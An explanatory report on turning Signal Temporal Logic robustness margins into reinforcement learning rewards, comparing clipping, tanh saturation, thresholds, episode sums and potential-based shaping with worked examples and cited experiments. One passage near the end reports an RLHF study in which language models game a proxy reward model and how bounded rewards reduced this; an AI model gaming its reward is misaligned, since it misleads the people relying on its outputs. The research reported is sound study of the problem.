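*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) gives some idea of how useful a surplus is when conditions change. Beirami and Islam trained an agent to hold a simulated F-16 fighter at a set airspeed. The STL requirement was that the relative error stay within a tolerance during the last seconds of each run. They left this formula out of the reward, which penalized any error and added a bonus for staying within 5%. They then tested the agent, without retraining, under disturbances and tighter tolerances, with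 20 runs per condition.

| Tolerance and final period | Disturbances | Average robustness | Runs that satisfied the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10 seconds | none | 0.044 | 100% |
| 4%, 8 seconds | mild | 0.030 | 100% |
| 3%, 6 seconds | moderate | 0.016 | 90% |
| 2%, 5 seconds | strong | 0.006 | 60% |

The margin in the first row is close to the maximum of 0.05. Most of the later decline comes from tightening the tolerance from 5% to 2%, which removes 0.03 by definition. The disturbances account for only about 0.008, so the agent would probably have stayed within the original 5% in nearly every run. An agent at the edge of the 5% band would have had no margin to absorb the disturbances.

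The same study also has an example where clipping would make a statistic less misleading. With either of two safety filters added to the agent, average robustness in the hardest condition was 0.017, but 75% of runs satisfied the formula with one filter and 95% with the other. Large margins in some runs can offset violations in others. Clipping each run's positive robustness to zero before averaging would prevent this.

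A designer who wants to keep a preference among acceptable behaviours can build one in. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first construct a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any path inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube, the reward at each moment is

k × (radius − distance from the centre)

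This is positive inside the tube and highest at its centre, so the incentive for surplus never disappears but cannot exceed k times the radius. For the delivery robot, a tube covering detours from 0 to 1 metre would make 0.5 metres the best choice. However, a detour of 2 metres would get a negative reward even though it meets both requirements. The box-shaped version has a different weakness because it adds up a margin for each dimension, which lets a good position in one dimension compensate for leaving the tube in another.

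### A minimum robustness as a constraint

The required surplus can also be a constraint, with another quantity as the objective. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Guided Policy Improvement for Satisfying STL Tasks using Funnel Adaptation*, look for the behaviour with the lowest cost among those whose robustness ρ is at least a chosen ρ_min. Their algorithm adds a penalty to the cost:

penalty = λ (ρ_min − min(ρ_min, ρ))³

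The inner minimum clips robustness at the required surplus, ρ_min. With ρ_min = 0.05, robustness values of 0.05 and 0.2 both receive a penalty of 0. Over 50 rounds of training, λ rises from 0.5 to 5000. At first, the penalty is 0.58 for a robustness of −1 and almost 0 for a robustness of 0, so the search concentrates on large violations. By the end, even a robustness of 0 receives a penalty of 0.63.

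The cube makes the penalty very flat near the threshold, so the best trade-off with the task cost always falls short of the threshold. Suppose the delivery robot uses this penalty with its clearance in metres and ρ_min = 0.5. The best detour is then 0.5 − √(0.1/λ), which is 0.05 metres when λ = 0.5 and 0.496 metres when λ = 5000. With a threshold of 0, the robot would end up 4 millimetres inside the forbidden zone even when λ = 5000, so it needs a positive threshold to stay outside.

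In the simpler experiment, a robot had to avoid an obstacle, reach a goal region of radius 0.2 within 10 seconds and stay there. The threshold of 0.05 meant stopping within 0.15 of the centre and clearing the obstacle by at least 0.05. The cost combined energy use with arrival time. The weight on arrival time, not any extra robustness, determined whether the ideal robot hurried or used all 10 seconds.

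With a high weight on arrival time, the ideal robot arrives after 4.37 seconds, but in a sample run the basic algorithm produced one that settled in the goal region only after 9.82 seconds. The full method reduced this to 4.90 seconds. It uses "funnels", minimum margins that change over time and that a simple guiding controller is meant to maintain while the algorithm searches. Varnai and Dimarogonas optionally clip the funnels at ρ_min too, so that the controller does not enforce more robustness than necessary.

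The experiments didn't vary the threshold, so they don't show how much it reduced the cost. A threshold also makes a task harder. In Varnai and Dimarogonas's experiment with two regions, the 0.05 threshold lengthens the shortest trip between the regions from 1.01 to 1.11. They also report that the way λ increases significantly affects performance and needs tuning.

### Limiting the cost of a violation

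Clipping the margin from below, by contrast, keeps a few enormous penalties from dominating training. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates future reward, by minimizing its squared error. An error of 1,000 on one attempt then counts as much as an error of 1 on each of a million attempts.

Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, tested this kind of clipping. One term in their reward favored being close to a target position, and another penalized squared speed. They compared three versions of the speed penalty on a Pendubot (a two-link pendulum the agent must balance upright) and a Franka robot arm. The table gives results for one random seed.

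| System | Speed penalty | Average time held at the target (seconds) | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | none | 6.87 | 320 |
| | not clipped | 0.018 | 26,500,000 |
| | clipped at 4 | 5.72 | 1,040 |
| Franka arm | none | 14.58 | 0.5 |
| | not clipped | 0.008 | 1,090 |
| | clipped at 4 | 9.46 | 149 |

Clipping turned complete failure into reasonable success, and runs with five seeds showed the same pattern. But both systems did best with no speed penalty, so clipping mainly limited the damage from a term the task did not need. The experiment is good evidence that extreme negative rewards can ruin training, but only indirect evidence about robustness, because speed here is not an STL margin.

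Varnai and Dimarogonas limit the effect of extreme penalties without clipping them. In each round, they scale the penalties of 100 sampled attempts by a chosen quantile instead of the largest penalty, so a few very bad attempts can't shrink the differences among the better ones.

If the margin is clipped from below, an agent may start in the flat part. In the arm task of Li and colleagues, the goal margin is −1.8 when the hand starts 2 units away. If the designer clips it at −1, moving the hand closer doesn't raise the clipped margin until the hand is within 1.2 units of the goal. The limit should therefore lie beyond the violations that an untrained agent typically produces, unless another term provides guidance, as the position term did for the Pendubot.

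A reward can also go flat without clipping. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a task language with STL's robustness and rewards the agent for changes in that robustness. This reward is zero once the robustness can no longer change, so the method adds a term that restores a signal after a safety violation.

### Ignoring positive margins in a speed controller

Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, clipped the margin at zero in simulated driving. They took their requirements from a verified model of a vehicle instead of an STL formula. They derived a monitor from the model, a logical condition that checks whether the agent's latest choice of acceleration is safe, and scored it much as STL scores a formula.

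Qian and Mitsch leave satisfied equalities out when they compute the margin of an "and". A condition such as "acceleration equals full braking" has a margin of 0 when it holds and a negative margin otherwise, so including it in an ordinary minimum would give 0 even when all the other margins were positive.

The basic rule gives the agent only the task reward when the monitor is satisfied, and adds the negative robustness to that reward when it is not. The rule leaves out positive robustness because it is largest deep inside the safe region, so rewarding it could make the agent too cautious to make progress.

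The rule penalizes small violations only slightly. Suppose the task reward at each step lies between −1 and 0. An action that violates the monitor by 0.1 loses 0.1 but might gain 0.5 in task reward. Qian and Mitsch therefore propose subtracting an offset equal to the magnitude of the worst possible task reward, here 1. If the offset applies only to violations, every unsafe step scores below −1, which is lower than any safe step. This guarantee covers only single steps, so a violation could still increase the total reward over the episode.

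An offset also changes what a noisy agent does at the boundary. If each violation subtracts an extra 1 from the delivery robot's reward, the best detour with the margin clipped at zero grows from 10 to 23 centimetres, and the chance of a violation falls from 15% to about 1%. Because the penalty jumps at the boundary, the robot has a reason to keep away from it even though extra margin adds no reward.

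### Scaling functions that keep the sign

Qian and Mitsch also let the designer reshape the robustness r with any function that maps 0 to 0 and never changes the sign, and they give three examples.

| Function | If r is positive | If r is negative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | r | r³ | make violations more costly |
| Boundary preference | 1/r | r | stay just inside the limit |
| Distance preference | e^(−(r − 1.5)²) | r | keep a chosen distance from the limit |

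The cubic penalty turns −2 into −8 but −0.5 into −0.125, so it shrinks violations smaller than one unit. Its effect therefore depends on the unit chosen. Driving 0.5 metres per second too fast gives a penalty of 0.125, while the same excess written as 1.8 kilometres per hour gives 5.8.

The boundary preference gives a reward of 1 at a margin of 1, 10 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.01, then drops to 0 at the limit. The reward still distinguishes satisfaction from violation, but it reverses the order of the satisfying behaviours, so the highest rewards are right next to a violation. This makes it a risky objective if there is any sensor noise.

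Of the three, only the distance preference peaks at a margin away from the limit. It is highest at 1.5 and falls to about 0.1 at margins of 0 and 3. If the delivery robot's designer moves the peak to 1, the robustness term is highest at two detours, 0.5 and 3.5 metres, because the smaller scaled margin is 1 at both. The task cost then favours the shorter detour and reduces it slightly, to 0.46 metres. Both preferences work only in a reward that keeps positive margins, and the basic rule discards positive margins.

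For their experiments, Qian and Mitsch used a fourth function that scales only the parts of the monitor concerned with speed. It takes the cube root of an excess below one unit and the cube of a larger one. An excess of 0.125 gives a penalty of 0.5 and an excess of 2 gives a penalty of 8, so the function doesn't shrink small excesses as the plain cube does. A companion function penalizes slow driving only mildly, with a penalty of 2 for driving 8 units below the limit.

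### The driving experiment

The agent set the simulated car's acceleration to between −3 and 3 metres per second squared every tenth of a second. The speed limit was 50, 80 and 40 km/h over three successive 250-metre stretches, then 50 km/h after that. The baseline reward had hand-written penalties for slow driving, energy use, jerky driving and speeding. The other rewards replaced the speeding penalty with a term from the monitor.

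Qian and Mitsch used two versions of the monitor. The first requires the car to slow down before a lower limit begins. With their constants, a car travelling at 80 km/h has to start braking fully about 66 metres before the 40 km/h zone. The margin therefore becomes negative while the car is still within the current limit, which restores some of the warning that clipping at zero removes. Mitsch later stressed the advantage of giving the agent feedback about an unsafe action before it leads to an actual violation. The second version only requires the car to meet the current limit by the end of its zone. They made this requirement deliberately odd to test whether the monitor can steer what the agent learns.

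| Reward | Monitor | Epochs until training levelled off | Driving after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 3,000 | generally closest to the limit |
| Clipped at zero, with offset | first | 1,250 | some agents safe with a larger gap to the limit, others too fast when a lower limit began |
| Clipped at zero, with offset | second | 1,750 | larger gap, no violation of the monitor |
| Scaled speed terms | second | 3,000 | sped up towards the end of the 80 km/h zone and carried the speed into the 40 km/h zone |
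| Potential-based (rewards changes in the margin) | second | 2,250 | larger gap, no violation of the monitor |

The baseline agent also scored highest on the baseline reward, as expected, since it was the only agent trained on it. The clipped rewards levelled off sooner, even though the agents trained on them used a learning rate a tenth of the baseline's.

The larger gap is surprising, because an agent that gets no reward for surplus margin should drive up to the limit. The predictive monitor may explain part of the gap, since its boundary is stricter than the legal limit when a lower limit is ahead. Random exploration during training may also have reduced the expected reward for driving close to the limit, as noise does for the delivery robot. Or the agents with the lower learning rate may have stopped improving before they learned to drive that close.

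The baseline penalized speeding with a separate term, so it was not an unclipped version of the same reward. No two runs differed only in whether positive margins counted. The study therefore shows that agents can learn from a clipped margin, and that clipping does not guarantee they will stay close to the limit, but it does not measure how much over-satisfaction clipping prevents.

It is also unclear how the experiments applied the offset. The printed formula, min(0, robustness) − 1, subtracts 1 whether or not the monitor is satisfied. If all episodes have the same length, subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the offset would not have penalized violations relative to satisfaction any more than the robustness alone did. If the code subtracted 1 only for violations, as the basic rule implies, the offset would have added the intended extra penalty.

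The agent that sped into the 40 km/h zone had the second monitor, which does not require the car to slow down in advance. But the clipped and potential-based agents had the same monitor and did not violate it, so the scaling is the likelier cause. A swap in one line of the paper may explain the problem. The line exchanges the inputs of the two speed functions, which would penalise speeding lightly and slow driving heavily. This could be a misprint, but if the code contained the same swap, the reward favoured the agent's speeding.

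## Saturating margins with tanh

Clipping stops the reward from rising abruptly, at a single limit. A designer who wants it to level off gradually can pass each margin f through the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve:

tanh(f/s), where tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

The scale factor s has the same unit as the margin. The result always lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as f. Its slope is

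(1/s) × (1 − tanh²(f/s))

This is largest at the satisfaction boundary, where f = 0 and the slope is 1/s, and it fades towards zero on both sides.

| Margin | tanh(f/s) | Slope, compared with the slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5s | 0.46 | 79% |
| s | 0.76 | 42% |
| 2s | 0.96 | 7% |
| 3s | 0.995 | 1% |
| 5s | 0.9999 | 0.02% |

With s = 0.5 metres, the delivery robot's first half-metre of surplus clearance adds 0.76 to its score, the second adds 0.20 and the third adds 0.03. This reflects the value of clearance better than a reward that grows by the same amount with every metre.

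### One shared curve leaves every ranking alone

Tanh is strictly increasing, so a larger margin always gives a larger value. It is also odd, which means that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Let g be any function with these two properties. Then, for any two margins a and b:

- min(g(a), g(b)) = g(min(a, b)), because g keeps the smaller margin smaller.
- max(g(a), g(b)) = g(max(a, b)), for the same reason.
- −g(a) = g(−a), because g is odd.

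Robustness uses no other operations, since "always", "eventually" and "until" are only minima and maxima over time. So if a designer applies g to every predicate, g can be moved outside each operator in turn, from the innermost to the outermost, and the final result is g(ordinary robustness).

For example, the robot that had to avoid an obstacle and reach a door had a smallest obstacle margin of 0.2 metres and a largest door margin of 0.4 metres. With s = 0.5, these become tanh(0.2/0.5) = 0.38 and tanh(0.4/0.5) = 0.66, so the obstacle margin is still the smaller one.

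A tanh with one shared s therefore bounds the reward but never changes which of two behaviours scores higher, so it doesn't solve the unit problem. With s = 1 and the battery in percentage points, the delivery robot scores 0.995 for a 3-metre detour and 0.76 for a 1-metre detour. With the battery as a fraction, it scores 0.10 and 0.29 for the same detours. The best detour is still 3.64 metres with percentage points and 0.36 metres with fractions, as it was without tanh. Masking is also unchanged.

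Only a separate s for each predicate changes the priorities, and it does so in a familiar way:

min(tanh(f₁/s₁), tanh(f₂/s₂)) = tanh(min(f₁/s₁, f₂/s₂))

The right-hand side applies tanh to the result of ordinary normalization. With s₁ = 0.5 metres and s₂ = 10 percentage points, the best detour is 1.33 metres, the same as when the designer divided by those numbers without applying tanh.

Donzé and Maler's guarantee also holds once the value is converted back to ordinary robustness. With s = 0.5, a value of 0.38 corresponds to an ordinary robustness of 0.2 metres, so the verdict holds for errors smaller than that. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.5 gives 0.19, which is a safe underestimate because tanh(x) is never larger than x for positive x.

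Oddness matters only if the formula contains "not". The logistic function, a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1, is increasing but not odd. It maps a margin of −2 to 0.12, so a violated predicate gets a positive score, and changing the sign of that score gives −0.12 instead of the 0.88 that the negated predicate should get. Subtracting one half from the logistic function fixes both problems. A curve that is gentler for negative margins than for positive ones is also not odd, so a designer who wants one should first rewrite the formula without "not".

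### Why averages and sums are different

The proof depends on a minimum or maximum always returning one of its inputs. An average produces a new number, so it matters whether tanh is applied before or after averaging.

| Margins | Average | Average after tanh, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The same shared tanh now reverses the order. It shrinks the credit for the single large margin, so the balanced behaviour wins.

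The two numbers in each row could also be the robustness at two successive time steps. An agent rewarded at every step maximizes the sum of its rewards over time, so a shared tanh can change which run the agent prefers even when each step's formula uses only minima and maxima.

Designers have the most reason to bound robustness when they add several robustness values together. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, score each demonstration by a weighted sum of its robustness values for several requirements. They suggest using tanh or a piecewise linear function to bring the values to similar scales before adding them.

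But some requirements can never get close to the shared upper limit of 1. In the driving simulator that Puranic and colleagues used in their later work on priorities, a car had to stay within 0.3 metres of the lane centre. The margin is therefore at most 0.3, which limits the score to tanh(0.3), or 0.29. A speed margin of only 5 miles per hour scores 0.9999. If the lane distance were in feet, the tolerance would be about 1 and perfect lane-keeping would score about 0.76. The paper mentions no scale factor inside the tanh, and without one the unit still determines how much each requirement can contribute to a sum.

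### Choosing s when clearance has a cost

A task cost turns the reward into a sum, so the shape of the curve starts to matter even with a single requirement. Suppose the delivery robot only has to clear the obstacle, and each metre of detour costs 0.3. It then maximizes

tanh(d/s) − 0.3d

The robot stops adding clearance when the slope of the tanh has fallen to 0.3. Solving for d gives

d = s × artanh(√(1 − 0.3s))

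where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

| s (metres) | Slope at the boundary | Best d (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |

A larger s stretches the curve, so the reward keeps rising for longer, but it also makes the curve shallower near the boundary. Up to about s = 1.9, the stretching has the larger effect and the detour grows. After that the detour shrinks, reaching 0 at s = 3.33. At s = 4 the slope is at most 0.25, which is below the per-unit penalty for the detour, so extra clearance never increases the total reward.

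A designer who chooses a softer curve to make the robot more cautious might instead remove its safety margin altogether. The outcome can be worse than the last row shows, because d = 0 is the best choice only if the robot cannot pass closer than the required metre. If it can, and still gains 0.3 for each metre closer, it scores 0.055 for driving straight into the obstacle (d = −1) and 0 for keeping exactly the required metre away (d = 0).

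Tanh also gives the designer less direct control than clipping, because the surplus clearance depends on the penalty per metre of clearance as well as on the scale factor. When the designer divided the clearance margin by half a metre and clipped the result at 1, the robot chose 0.5 metres for any penalty between 0 and 2 per metre. With tanh and s = 0.5, it chooses 1.09 metres if the penalty is 0.1, 0.80 metres if it is 0.3 and 0.44 metres if it is 1. The advantage is that the robot takes more clearance where the penalty is lower.

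Fixing the upper limit at 1 causes part of the trouble with a large s. The designer can multiply the curve by s, which keeps the slope at the boundary at 1 for any s. The robot then maximizes s × tanh(d/s) − 0.3d, and the best detour is always 1.21 × s, so the surplus always grows with s. With several requirements, the designer must take the minimum first and then multiply it by one common number. If each margin is multiplied by its own s inside the minimum, the reward again compares metres with percentage points.

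Other bounded curves have this constant slope built in. One example is

f / √(1 + (f/κ)²)

It has a slope of 1 at zero and levels off at κ. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) applies it to the difference between each attempt's reward and a reference value for a group of attempts, not to STL margins. There, a large κ leaves moderate rewards almost undistorted but gives less protection against outliers than a small one. The curve flattens much more slowly than tanh. At five times the scale factor, its slope is still 0.75% of the slope at zero, about 40 times the figure for tanh.

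### Where the signal disappears

In exact arithmetic, tanh(x) is always less than 1. Computers store a limited number of digits, so tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 once x reaches about 9 in single precision, the format most neural networks use, or about 19 in double precision.

This can undo the ranking that the proof guarantees. For example, if an engine must stay below 4780 revolutions per minute (rpm), the unscaled margin is 780 at 4000 rpm and 80 at 4700 rpm, and tanh returns exactly 1 for both. In single precision, the reward varies only within about 9 rpm of the limit. Everywhere else it gives only the sign of the margin, which is the yes-or-no reward that robustness was supposed to replace. Dividing the margin by 500 rpm before applying tanh would give 0.92 and 0.16.

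The signal becomes too weak to use long before rounding removes it. Raising a scaled margin from 5 to 6 adds 0.00008 to the reward, which the ordinary randomness of training can easily hide.

Tanh also flattens large violations, which is more serious than flattening large surpluses because an agent far from satisfying a requirement still needs a reward that indicates which way to go. An agent with plenty of surplus has little left to learn about that requirement. One example of the problem is the robot that must come within 0.5 metres of a door, with s = 0.5.

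| Distance to the door (metres) | Margin (metres) | tanh(margin/0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −5.5 | −1.0000000 |
| 4 | −3.5 | −0.9999983 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.995 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.762 |

Driving the first two metres towards the door adds less than two millionths to the reward, while going from 2 metres away to 1 adds 0.23. A robot that starts 6 metres away gets almost no more reward for approaching the door than for wandering about, and may never get close enough for the reward to guide it.

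A single s therefore has to suit both the surplus the designer wants and the violations the agent will produce. This is easy for clearance, because the robot cannot be closer than 0 metres to the obstacle. The margin never falls below −1, and with s = 0.5 the slope there is still 7% of its maximum. The door is harder. With s = 2 metres, the starting value is −0.992 and the first two metres of progress add 0.05, but parking at the centre, with a margin of 0.5, scores only 0.24. When the task score is the minimum over all requirements, it cannot exceed 0.24, which leaves little room to reward surplus on the other requirements.

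The flattening prevents enormous penalties, as clipping from below does. But a clipped margin keeps its full slope up to the limit, whereas tanh has lost more than half of its slope at a violation of size s.

### Tanh in a prediction task

The most direct comparisons of raw and tanh-bounded robustness come from work on predicting robustness. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) estimates how robustly a system satisfies a new formula from its robustness values for other formulas, without running the system again.

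To score how similar two formulas are, they draw 10,000 random signals, multiply the two formulas' robustness values on each signal and average the products. Formulas that tend to hold and fail together therefore get a high score. The rescaled score is the "kernel", or similarity measure, used in a standard regression method. The regression predicts a new formula's robustness from the training formulas, giving more weight to similar ones.

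The signals mostly stay between −3 and 3, so "x is at least 10" and "x is at least 10 million" are both practically always false, but their robustness values are around −10 and −10 million. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore also test a normalized robustness, which applies tanh with s = 1 to every predicate. Both values then become almost exactly −1.

By the earlier proof, the normalized robustness on any one signal is the tanh of the ordinary robustness. Normalizing can still change the predictions, because a few huge values can otherwise dominate the kernel's average over signals and the regression's squared errors.

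Bortolussi and colleagues used 1,000 training formulas. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for single signals and 500 times for averages over 5,000 signals. The table gives the mean relative error in the median repetition.

| What the method predicts | Quantities in the signal | Error, ordinary robustness | Error, with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness on one signal | 1 | 0.189 | 0.086 |
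| Average robustness over 5,000 signals | 1 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Average robustness over 5,000 signals | 2 | 0.181 | 0.039 |
| Average robustness over 5,000 signals | 3 | 0.210 | 0.048 |

These gains look larger than they are, because tanh changes the target along with the prediction. Predicting 5 when the true value is 3 is a relative error of 67%, but only 0.5% after tanh is applied to both. The sign gives a fairer comparison, since tanh never changes it. For single signals with one quantity, the predicted sign was right in 98.9% of cases with ordinary robustness and 99.5% with tanh, which roughly halves an already small number of wrong signs.

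The experiment also didn't test the extreme case that motivates the normalization. The thresholds in the random formulas came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 10 would practically never occur, let alone one of 10 million. The benefit might be greater with thresholds that vary more.

The experiment tests only prediction, with no controller acting to raise the robustness, so it can't show whether tanh reduces over-satisfaction or slows recovery from a bad start. Bounded rewards may well make a critic's estimates easier to fit, since a critic also fits them by squared error, but a reward that is easy to predict can still lead to poor behaviour.

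### Evidence from training

A literature search turned up no controlled comparison of tanh with raw or clipped robustness in STL training. Such a comparison would use the same formula, learning algorithm and reward timing throughout and change only the treatment of the margins.

Puranic et al. and *Video2STL* both reported good results with tanh, but they compared complete reward designs. Their results therefore show that training can succeed with tanh, but not that tanh helps.

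Singh and Saha did run a controlled comparison, with five ways of combining margins on six simulated robots, but none of the five passes the margins through tanh. The penalty for uneven margins in their own measure does contain a related curve, the error function erf, which also levels off at 1. Before division by the number of margins, the penalty is

gap × erf(0.3 × gap)

where the gap is the difference between the largest and smallest margins. For a gap of 0.5 the penalty is about a sixth of the gap, and for a gap of 2 it is about 60%. The penalty keeps growing with the gap, so this use of erf does not bound anything, and because the measure is built on a sum, the proof for minima and maxima doesn't apply to it.

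Singh and Saha also varied the factor of 0.3, which sets how quickly the erf levels off. The robots generally travelled farthest at 0.3, and their distance tended to fall as the factor rose. This is some evidence that the scale inside a saturating curve affects what an agent learns. It is little help in choosing a value for other tasks, because the margins here mix speeds, heights and angles, and a factor that suits one set of units would not suit another.

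The closest controlled evidence comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to produce answers that score highly with a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Pushing that score too high can make the answers worse, because the score is only a proxy for those preferences. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower ceiling on the reward substantially reduced this problem. The proxy reward fell while the win rate (the share of comparisons that the model's answers won) rose, as also happened with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.

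The same experiments compared several S-shaped curves. Curves centred on the model's rewards at the start of training gave higher win rates than uncentred ones. The proposed explanation is that the model began where the curve was steepest. A curve shifted to the right slowed early progress because its start was shallow, and reward hacking followed later in training, after the curve rose and abruptly levelled off.

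Unlike a learned preference score, an STL margin such as the distance to an obstacle doesn't become less accurate when it is large, so the finding about ceilings applies only loosely. The finding about where the curve is steepest seems more relevant, because tanh is steepest at the satisfaction boundary and an untrained agent usually starts well below it. For the robot 6 metres from its door, a tanh with s = 0.5 has much the same shape as the curve that was shifted to the right, which is flat at first, rises suddenly, then flattens again.

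## How sums, chance and added rewards change the priorities

Applying the same tanh to every margin never changes which of two runs has the higher robustness. But a policy can produce a different run each time, and an agent in training maximizes its average reward over those runs, often summed over many time steps. Two rewards that rank single runs identically can therefore lead to different policies.

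### Averages over chance

Suppose policy A always produces a run with robustness 1, while policy B produces a run with robustness 5 half the time and −1 the other half.

| Score for each run | Average for A | Average for B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1 | 2 | B |
| tanh of robustness | 0.76 | 0.12 | A |
| Robustness clipped at 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1 if satisfied, 0 if violated | 1 | 0.5 | A |

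Policy B violates its formula in half of its runs but has the higher average robustness, because a large surplus in one run offsets a violation in another. The other three scores limit how much a surplus can contribute.

Multiplying the score by a positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine change) cannot reverse such a comparison, because every policy's average changes in the same way. If the score is 10 times the robustness plus 3, A averages 13 and B averages 23. A curved function can reverse the comparison, and whether it does can depend on its scale factor. With a shared tanh(robustness/s), the agent prefers A if s is below about 3.2 and B if s is larger.

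A bounded score can be the less cautious choice. Suppose policy C always has robustness 0.5, while policy D has 2 in 90% of runs and −20 in the other 10%. The average robustness is 0.5 for C and −0.2 for D, but after tanh the averages are 0.46 and 0.77. Tanh maps −20 to nearly the same value as −2, so D's rare disasters lower its average only a little. Clipping at 1, with no lower limit, leaves the −20 unchanged, so D averages −1.1 while C still averages 0.5.

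If a run scores 1 for satisfying the specification and 0 for violating it, the average score is the probability of satisfaction. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a stricter 0-or-1 score based on temporal robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. A run scores 1 if its temporal robustness reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, so exceeding the threshold doesn't raise the score.

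*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compares maximizing the probability of satisfaction with maximizing average robustness. It proves that for some systems, maximizing average robustness also maximizes the probability of satisfaction, but policies A and B show that this isn't true in general. If no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, so that objective can't distinguish between them. Average robustness still favours the nearest miss, although which miss is nearest depends on the units.

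In two simulated navigation tasks, Jones and colleagues found that training on average robustness gave better results by both measures. They describe this as an advantage when training episodes are limited, so the result is mainly evidence that graded scores are easier to learn from.

### Sums over time

The robustness of a whole run is computed from minima and maxima over time, whereas standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a sum of rewards. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* gives this mismatch as one reason why a designer cannot apply such an algorithm directly to the formula. If the agent instead receives the current margin as its reward at every step, a run that violates the formula can have a higher total reward than one that satisfies it.

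| Requirement | Margins at three steps | Sum | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 3, 3, −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Always | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Eventually | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Eventually | −5, −5, 0.5 | −9.5 | 0.5 |

Clipping each margin at 1 corrects the "always" example, where the sums become 1 and 3. It does not correct the "eventually" example, where the successful run scores badly because it passes through states far from the goal.

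### Episode length and completion bonuses

Qian and Mitsch point out that when a designer adds a safety term to a task reward, the relative size of the two terms can determine which takes priority. If the rewards are summed over an episode, the number of steps also matters.

Suppose the delivery robot receives its clearance margin as a reward at every step, plus a bonus of 100 when it delivers its parcel, which ends the episode. It can wait in an open part of the hall for all 100 steps with a margin of 3, or deliver the parcel in 40 steps with a margin of 1.

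| Reward at each step | Total for waiting | Total for delivering | Bonus at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 300 | 140 | 260 |
| Margin clipped at 1 | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| Clipped at 1, with a limit of 200 steps | 200 | 140 | 160 |
| Clipped at 1, with time steps half as long | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Margin clipped at 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Clipping at 1 makes delivery the better choice, but doubling the time limit or halving the time step reverses the preference again. The shorter time step has this effect even though it doesn't change the robot's physical behaviour. The sampling rate and the episode length therefore both act as weights on the safety term.

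Subtracting 1 from the clipped reward at each step also removes the incentive to wait, because waiting then earns 0 and delivering earns 100. The rule about positive affine changes still holds, because it applies to a run's total score, and a constant at every step changes that total more in a long episode than in a short one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that such a shift can change the best policy when episodes can end early.

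When rewards are negative, ending an episode early can give a higher total, even if it ends in a crash. A robot with a margin of −0.5 for 100 steps gets a total reward of −50. If it instead crashes after 10 steps and receives a penalty of 20, its total is −25.

Discounting limits how much an agent can gain by waiting. With a discount factor γ, the learner multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth at most 1/(1 − γ) in total, or 100 when γ = 0.99. If the robot keeps its full clipped margin on the way, any bonus above 100 makes delivery better than waiting, however long the episode lasts.

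### Shaping terms that cancel

A designer may want robustness to guide the agent during training without changing which policy is best. Potential-based reward shaping can do this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that indicates how promising the state is. The agent then receives its ordinary reward, called the base reward here, plus

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the door. A robot that moves from 6 metres away to 4, 2 and then 0.1 receives extra rewards of 2, 2 and 1.9, which add up to 5.9. Any other route between the same two points also gives 5.9, since every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. The robot can't gain by driving back and forth, because each retreat subtracts the reward that the approach added.

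Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the total for an episode of N steps:

shaped total = base total + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent doesn't choose its first state, so the last term cannot affect its decisions. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, and traced some well-known failures of hand-made rewards to terms without this form. A recent review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), sets out the conditions for this result. The term for the final state fades to zero in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, but in a task that ends the designer has to deal with that term directly.

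### What the final state leaves behind

Grześ shows how the potential of the final state can change the best policy. One end state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. For an agent one step away from both, in a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards with γ = 0.99 are 109.9 and 990. The agent therefore prefers the end state with no reward, as it would for any γ above about 0.10.

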